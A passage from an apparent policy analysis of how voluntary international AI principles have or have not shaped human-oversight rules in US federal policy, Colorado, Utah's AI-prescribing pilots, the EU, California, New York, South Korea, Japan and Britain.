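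MeriTalk (2025), a trade publication on government technology, judged that the new memorandum closely follows the old one, which is fair with respect to the main structure. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, train the people who operate it and stop using it if they cannot meet the minimum practices. But the omissions matter to the people affected by the decisions. Suppose a federal agency uses AI to refuse a tenant a place in public housing. In 2024 it would have had to tell her that AI had contributed to the refusal, and let her deal with a person instead if that was practicable. The agency must still offer her a human review where appropriate, but she may not know there is an automated decision to contest.

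The exemption for pilots could matter even more, because an agency could automate refusals in one city for six months and apply the minimum practices only "where practicable". The new approach also leaves more to each agency. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that agencies with little money, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to build safeguards.

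### Why did human review survive?

The Trump administration kept human review even though it had revoked Biden's order, partly because of domestic law. Vought notes that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue the memorandum. The act also requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A president cannot revoke these duties the way he can revoke a predecessor's order, because only Congress can repeal them.

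Vought also relies on Executive Order 13960, Trump's December 2020 order calling for trustworthy AI in government. He cites none of the four international texts. The 2024 memorandum's list of minimum practices encouraged agencies to draw on "relevant international standards", but its example was a technical standard on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization.

None of this fully explains why officials kept the right to appeal. Vought does not attribute this right to a particular clause of the act or the order. Officials may simply have edited the 2024 text and kept what seemed reasonable. Many agencies also already had appeals procedures, which the memorandum lets them extend to decisions made with AI, so keeping the requirement added little work for them.

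The OECD may have had some indirect influence. Trump signed his 2020 order about eighteen months after his administration endorsed the OECD Principles, and officials may have had the Principles in mind when they drafted it. Even if they did, that would be very weak evidence that the Principles protected a right of appeal five years later.

The federal change therefore meets the first two conditions for a restraint but not the third. The OECD Principles cover agencies that use AI, and the United States had endorsed them, but there is no sign that they affected what OMB kept. OMB probably came closest to contradicting them when it dropped the duty to notify people. Clause 1.3 is meant to help people challenge an output, and they need that information to do so. But agencies can still choose to provide it, so the memorandum does not require them to fall short of the OECD's wording.

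### Colorado repeals a law that never took effect

Colorado's AI Act was the country's first comprehensive state AI law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It covered high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies would have had to manage the risk of discrimination and carry out impact assessments. People could have appealed adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible.

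The start date kept moving:

- In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed the act, which was due to take effect in February 2026.
- In 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.
- On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.
- On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

The replacement statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the broad duties on governance and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain any adverse outcome, and let them correct their data.

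The new law keeps a right to human review, but only in some cases. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, points out that many industries are exempt and that people cannot sue a company for violating their rights. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. However, Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the legislature removed exemptions that some federally regulated businesses had under the original 2024 act. Customers of those businesses may therefore gain protection that the original act would not have given them.

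Colorado loosened oversight of whole systems more than review of individual decisions. An impact assessment can reveal that hiring software rejects older applicants unusually often, a pattern that even a careful review of one rejection is much less likely to show.

The pressure for these changes came from within the United States. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a law firm's summary, describes the lawsuit and significant criticism from industry. The federal government added to the pressure in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC calls Colorado's act a prime target of his administration's efforts to override such laws. Polis had also supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress declined to enact.

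An executive order cannot repeal a state law. But if the federal government overrode Colorado's new law without replacing it, people there would lose a right to human review that no general federal law gives them. OMB's memorandum would not restore that right because it covers only federal agencies.

Colorado is also a difficult case for the second condition, endorsement, because the federal government endorsed the OECD Principles but Colorado's legislature never did. Federal officials could have cited the Principles to defend the state's law, since Adherents are supposed to promote them, but they attacked the law instead.

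### How Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend existing rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must consent. The suspension is temporary, and the company has to follow an agreed safety plan.

In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out what happens when a patient asks for a renewal:

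1. She proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working.
4. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or refers her to a physician.

The AI cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances, but it can renew antidepressants and blood thinners. To make this legal, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a renewal. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled.

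The acne pilot goes further because it doesn't require an earlier prescription from a clinician. Nolla Health launched it on 5 October 2026, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that patients pay from $4.99 a month. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photographs of their face, and the AI analyses them and recommends a treatment. The AI handles only mild to moderate acne and drugs applied to the skin, and human clinicians handle everything else.

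In both pilots, physicians do less checking as the number of patients grows.

| Physician review | Prescription renewals (Doctronic) | New acne prescriptions (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, after the AI has issued it | Next 1,000 patients | About the next 500 patients |
| Later | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Less rigorous checks |

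### The dispute over safety and access

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose.

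The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician was approving every renewal. Officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. Patients and pharmacists could ask for a physician at any time, and the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets.

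Utah's case for trying AI is largely about access to care. All but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. Patients who cannot get a renewal in time may stop taking a drug they need. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than the practice it replaces. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that people face long waits and high prices.

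This is a serious argument, and starting with full human review is a sensible way to test it, but the early phases are small. If physicians checked one decision for each of the first 250 patients and found no serious errors, the AI could still be making a serious error in about 1.2 percent of cases. That figure comes from a common rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases to get an upper limit on the true error rate with 95 percent confidence. For the first 100 acne patients, the limit would be 3 percent. After all 1,250 of Doctronic's early patients, it would fall to about 0.24 percent, but physicians would have checked most of those decisions only after the AI had sent the prescription.

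Doctronic cites a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 cases, but the company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and the cases were urgent-care consultations rather than renewals. In the pilot itself, reviewers rated the risk from disagreements between AI and clinicians as minor to moderate at worst, according to Hooper Lundy, a law firm that advises healthcare companies. That is encouraging, but those ratings come from the phase in which a physician could still correct the AI before the patient received anything. Doctronic's AI also cannot make some checks that a pharmacist can, such as measuring the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug (Drug Topics, 2026).

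The board's protest seems to have had some effect on procedure. Boyd told KSL that members of the licensing board had been involved in developing the acne pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

### Utah and UNESCO's rule on medical decisions

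Under UNESCO's paragraph 123(e), humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Both pilots comply in their first phase, when a physician approves each prescription. In the second phase, the pharmacy receives the prescription before any physician looks at it. A physician who then finds a mistake can contact the patient, but she is correcting a decision the AI has already made.

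Utah could defend the renewals by arguing that a clinician chose the treatment and the AI only continues it. The licensing board would reject that argument because it regards each refill as a new clinical decision. UNESCO doesn't say which view is right.

That defence does not apply to the acne pilot. From about the 101st patient, an AI can assess someone no clinician has examined for acne and prescribe a drug on its own. This departs more clearly from UNESCO's wording than anything the EU or the UK has done. It is also fairly harmless, because a mild skin cream is unlikely to injure anyone badly. UNESCO's paragraph makes no exception for minor conditions, so a government could reasonably think it too strict for acne and still support it for cancer treatment.

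But neither the United States nor Utah ever endorsed the Recommendation. The case meets the first condition, coverage, more clearly than any other in the American record, but it fails the second. In the board's letter and the state's reply, the two sides argued about patient safety, state law and who should have been consulted, and neither mentioned UNESCO.

Federal endorsement might not have changed much. States license doctors in the United States, so Utah's officials could have said that they had made no promise to UNESCO. Germany's federal states or Canada's provinces could say the same about matters they control. A text that only national governments endorse restrains a country less when its regional governments write many of the oversight rules.

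The OECD Principles, which the United States did endorse, would not have ruled out the pilots. Utah's monthly samples, the referrals to physicians and the state's power to end each agreement all fit the Principles' phrase "capacity for human agency and oversight".

### Does leaving a body show that its texts had force?

The timing of American policy changes suggests that UNESCO's AI Recommendation was not a burden on the United States. The American withdrawal from UNESCO could suggest the opposite, since a government that felt free to ignore the organization's standards would have little reason to leave because of them. But OMB weakened its safeguards more than three months before the government announced its departure in July 2025, and Utah launched both pilots while the United States was still a member. If the Recommendation had been an obstacle, officials would have had a reason to wait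 until the country had left.

AI was not among the reasons for the withdrawal, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the Recommendation is useless either. It mainly limits what UNESCO can do in future. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) argues that the United States will lose influence over international guidance on generative AI in education, among other subjects. American critics of a pilot like Utah's will also find it harder to appeal to the standards of an organisation their government has left.

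The fact that the United States remained an Adherent to the OECD Principles is no better evidence that they restrained it. The Principles did not prevent OMB from dropping the duty to notify people. The government had no need to leave, because it faced no visible consequences for dropping that duty.

The refusal in Paris is more informative. If officials had thought non-binding statements were meaningless, they could have signed this one and carried on as before. They may have expected critics to quote it against them later, which would mean that signing has some drawback. Or they may have wanted to show voters and AI companies that the new administration opposed regulation, and a public refusal was an easy way to do it.

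If the first explanation is right, voluntary standards have a problem, because governments that take their promises seriously will avoid making promises they expect to break, much as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties. The United States refused to join a new statement but did not withdraw from an older text that lets each government decide how much oversight is appropriate.

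## Have the texts become binding law, or taken its place?

A voluntary text may be most useful long before anyone proposes to weaken oversight. If its content becomes binding law, a process known as hardening, a later government needs a vote or a formal legal act to undo it. But a government that has endorsed a voluntary text may instead decide that it no longer needs a law.

Similar wording alone does not prove that a voluntary standard has become binding law, since the standard and the law may both derive from a third text. A law that cites the standard as its source is better evidence, as is wording that matches too closely to be a coincidence.

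### The OECD's definition in the EU's AI Act

The clearest example of a law borrowing from these texts is the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI partly through a list of techniques, such as machine learning. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. EU negotiators agreed on the Act a month later, and Article 3 repeats most of the OECD's wording. Under Recital 12, the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations.

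The EU probably had some influence on the OECD's text too. The OECD's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" had already appeared in the European Parliament's position of June 2023.

The definition decides which systems the AI Act covers, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise them. On human oversight, Recital 27 refers instead to voluntary ethics guidelines that a group of experts wrote for the Commission in 2019. The first of the guidelines' seven principles is "human agency and oversight". So a soft-law text on human oversight did help to prepare Article 14, but it was the EU's own, published a month before the OECD adopted its Principles. The OECD switched to the words "human agency and oversight" only in 2024, when the AI Act was nearly final, and may have taken them from Europe.

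### From a promise at Seoul to a legal duty

The EU, California and New York have built rules around the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul.

Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Negotiators agreed on this duty five months before the Seoul summit. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to write a framework, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks stay within those limits.

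This closely resembles the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments, and Article 56 of the Act called for the code to take account of international approaches. But the article does not mention Seoul, and the drafters could equally have used the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had before the summit. The resemblance therefore does not establish that the drafters borrowed from the Seoul commitments.

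The code improves on the Seoul commitments in two ways. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, which can fine a provider that breaks the underlying law. They must also assess the risk that people lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. But the code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments did, since signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks.

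Meta refused to sign, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act. Mistral AI signed, although it had never published the framework it promised at Seoul. If one of its models falls into the systemic-risk category, Mistral must now write a framework for the AI Office.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the law's findings, legislators say that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The findings show that the law borrowed from industry practice. The Seoul commitments helped to spread that practice, but the legislators do not credit them in the findings.

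SB 53 mainly makes disclosure binding. A company's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight mechanisms, but the company sets its own thresholds and the law doesn't require it to stop when a model reaches them. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

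An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York also gave up its strictest provision. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's SB 53. She presented it as building on California's framework, so its immediate source was another state's law. Once the act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

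Some companies wanted their promises to become law. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without it, developers would have a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A statute also applies to rivals, if they are large enough for it to cover. But while both states required developers by law to publish a framework, neither created a binding power to stop a model.

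### South Korea requires human supervision

South Korea has gone further. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and regulates "high-impact" AI, which significantly affects human life, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm, operators of such systems must:

- check before deployment whether their AI counts as high-impact;
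- explain its results and the main criteria behind them;
- draw up a plan to protect users;
- provide a mechanism for human intervention and supervision;
- keep records of what they did to make the system safe.

Operators of very large models have separate duties to manage risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science minister, according to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm. A Seoul signatory publishes its framework, whereas Korean law requires these operators to report to an official who can act on the information.

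South Korean law requires human supervision, but the penalties for neglecting it are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. According to Cooley, the ministry can impose it on a company that fails to tell users about AI, fails to appoint a required local representative, or defies an order or inspection. A hospital that left a diagnostic system unsupervised would apparently be fined for it only if it then refused a ministry order to correct the problem.

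The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not impose even these fines or open investigations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Companies must still comply during this period, but without investigations the ministry is unlikely to find out which ones do not. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

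The government had practical reasons for the delay. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, cites a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. One lawmaker had proposed postponing the whole act until 2029. Lee would prefer a phased timetable and higher penalties to a longer grace period. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government has not ruled out an extension, which officials said could depend on how international standards and market conditions evolve. A weak international standard could therefore give the government a reason to keep delaying the penalties.

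It is also unclear when the duty applies. At a seminar in Seoul, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a lender that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and that the act therefore does not cover it. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang wanted the law to rule out this reading. The welfare agency that automates housing benefit refusals could try the same argument if it had built its own software.

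At the same seminar, Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, raised the question of when a person should check an AI agent's work. If the check comes only at the end, the harm may already have happened, but if a person approves every step, there is little point in using an agent. He suggested that the rules distinguish tasks that need approval in advance from those an agent may complete alone. His suggestion is more precise than anything on human oversight in the OECD Principles.

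Legislators are still proposing changes to the act. An (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills in about six weeks last summer. One would classify AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact, and another would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance. Others would ease the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

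### Did the four texts shape the Korean act?

South Korea endorsed the OECD Principles, took part in adopting UNESCO's Recommendation and co-hosted the Seoul summit seven months before its parliament passed the act. There is little evidence linking the act to any of these.

The act describes AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning and reasoning, which is not the OECD's approach. Its separate definition of an AI system is closer to the OECD's, with references to autonomy, adaptability and outputs that affect real or virtual environments. But the drafters could have taken those words from the EU's AI Act, which was already complete.

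The idea of regulating high-risk AI also predates two of the four texts. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier version of the bill in February 2023, before the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments existed. By then South Korea also had its own voluntary ethics guidelines, which came from the science ministry in 2020 and aimed at "human-centred AI", according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. As in Europe, a domestic text is at least as plausible a source for the duty of human supervision as an international one.

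| Law or code | What resembles soft law | Evidence of borrowing | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Definition of an AI system | Documented: near-identical wording and a recital | The definition sets the Act's scope; Article 14 on oversight has another source |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework with a promise to stop | Strong resemblance to Seoul | Voluntary code, backed by a legal duty to reduce systemic risk |
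| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | Documented for industry practice, not for Seoul | Disclosure, and compliance with the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework | Documented for California's law | Mainly disclosure and incident reports |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Human supervision; definition of an AI system | Resemblance only | Human supervision, with fines on hold |

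### Japan's case for guidelines

Japan has relied on voluntary texts more openly than any other G7 country. In 2021 an expert group at its economy ministry concluded in *AI Governance in Japan* that binding rules for AI in general were unnecessary for the time being. The group preferred soft law, except in some specific fields, as a way to reconcile AI principles with innovation. In April 2024 the government issued guidelines for business that incorporate the Hiroshima principles.

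Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but the country still relies on guidelines. The act creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, and companies are expected to co-operate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but the act does not let them fine anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) points out that the act does not classify AI by risk or impact, so there is no category of system to which a duty of human oversight could apply.

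One article of the act instructs the government to prepare guidelines that reflect the purpose of international norms. This is an unusual form of hardening because the law requires the government to take soft law into account, but the resulting guidelines are also soft law.

Japan argues that AI changes faster than a parliament can legislate. The ministries revised the business guidelines within a year, whereas the EU needed about three years to negotiate the AI Act and then postponed its main requirements. Laws on privacy, medical devices and consumer protection already apply to AI. A detailed statute might also make companies focus on paperwork instead of the risks in their own products.

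The confusion in South Korea over which lenders the law covers gives this argument some support. Japanese organisations have also taken voluntary reporting under the Hiroshima Code more seriously than most. But officials can weaken a guideline as quickly as they can strengthen it. Japan's privacy law also contains no general right to human review of automated decisions, so even with a guideline in place, an applicant denied a loan by software would depend on the lender's goodwill for a review.

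It is hard to prove that guidelines displaced a law, because Japan might not have legislated even without them. The strongest evidence is the 2021 report, which treated soft law as an alternative to binding rules and chose it. Japan did not loosen any existing rule, however, because it had no general rule on AI oversight.

### An agreement as a reason to wait

Britain used a similar argument in a 2023 white paper. The government set out five principles for AI regulators, said they built on the OECD's, and declined to put them into law at first because rigid requirements could hold back innovation. It presented voluntary principles as the first step, but did not claim that endorsing the OECD Principles made a law unnecessary. Britain still has no general AI law.

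The most recent example, from Britain, concerns an international agreement that has not yet been reached. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight. On 30 November, when a committee of MPs asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to agree these principles in November 2027 and has no timetable for a bill.

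There is a case for this order, since a company that sells AI in twenty countries can follow one set of rules more easily than twenty, and a country that legislates alone may worry that developers will go elsewhere. Burnham also accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the summit. But if the talks fail or drag on, Britain will have postponed a binding law for the sake of a voluntary text.

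Companies have also proposed letting voluntary commitments take the place of legal requirements. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's voluntary code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains only a much narrower provision, which lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules.

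A voluntary text can also encourage governments to have fewer rules. On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina backed the US-proposed *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the principles, governments aim to rely on existing laws where possible, limit new rules to gaps those laws cannot fill, and weigh "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". They also aim to offer "experimental exemptions" from regulation in supervised settings, a description that fits Utah's prescribing pilots.

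Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the principles contain such a request, but the published text does not. The principles leave each country free to make its own policies. In a separate statement on AI, the G20 (2026) also acknowledged its earlier AI Principles, which derive from the OECD's.

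A minister can cite the OECD Principles to defend an oversight rule, and a colleague can cite the Carolina Principles to oppose it, because their government has endorsed both and neither text takes precedence.

### What would the Manchester Compact add?

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

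1. AI does what people want, and they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The Compact could first add precision. "Step in" is no clearer than the OECD's wording on override, but the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this December. The institute can build on earlier work. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first testing guidance from a network that includes institutes in the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea. If the new standards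 specified how quickly an operator must be able to halt an agent, for example, a tester could measure whether a product complied.

Independent assessment would be another improvement on the Hiroshima reports, which nobody checks. The institute has the expertise, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. A voluntary Compact would not change that unless governments also passed laws giving testers access, and Burnham wants agreement on the Compact before Britain considers such a law.

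The larger gap is that the experts would assess developers, whereas FATF examines governments. The British announcement mentions no reports by states, no published assessments of their laws and no penalty for a country that falls short. The G20 has no permanent secretariat to take on the work. South Korea is due to chair the group in 2028 and could continue the Compact, but a later host could drop it. A government that repealed an oversight rule would then face no more scrutiny than it does under the OECD Principles.

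The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. Neither can be confident today that the other is holding back, but shared tests and prompt incident reports could give each some assurance about the other's companies. The Carolina Principles show that both governments will sign a text favouring lighter rules. Getting them to accept one that slows their developers down will be much harder, and if Britain weakens the Compact until everyone agrees, it may contain no new commitments.

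The Compact's scope is also undecided. Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, so the standards may apply only to the most advanced models. If so, the Compact would not cover the right to have a person reconsider a refused benefit or loan, and Britain could sign it without changing the rules on automated decisions that it relaxed in February 2026.
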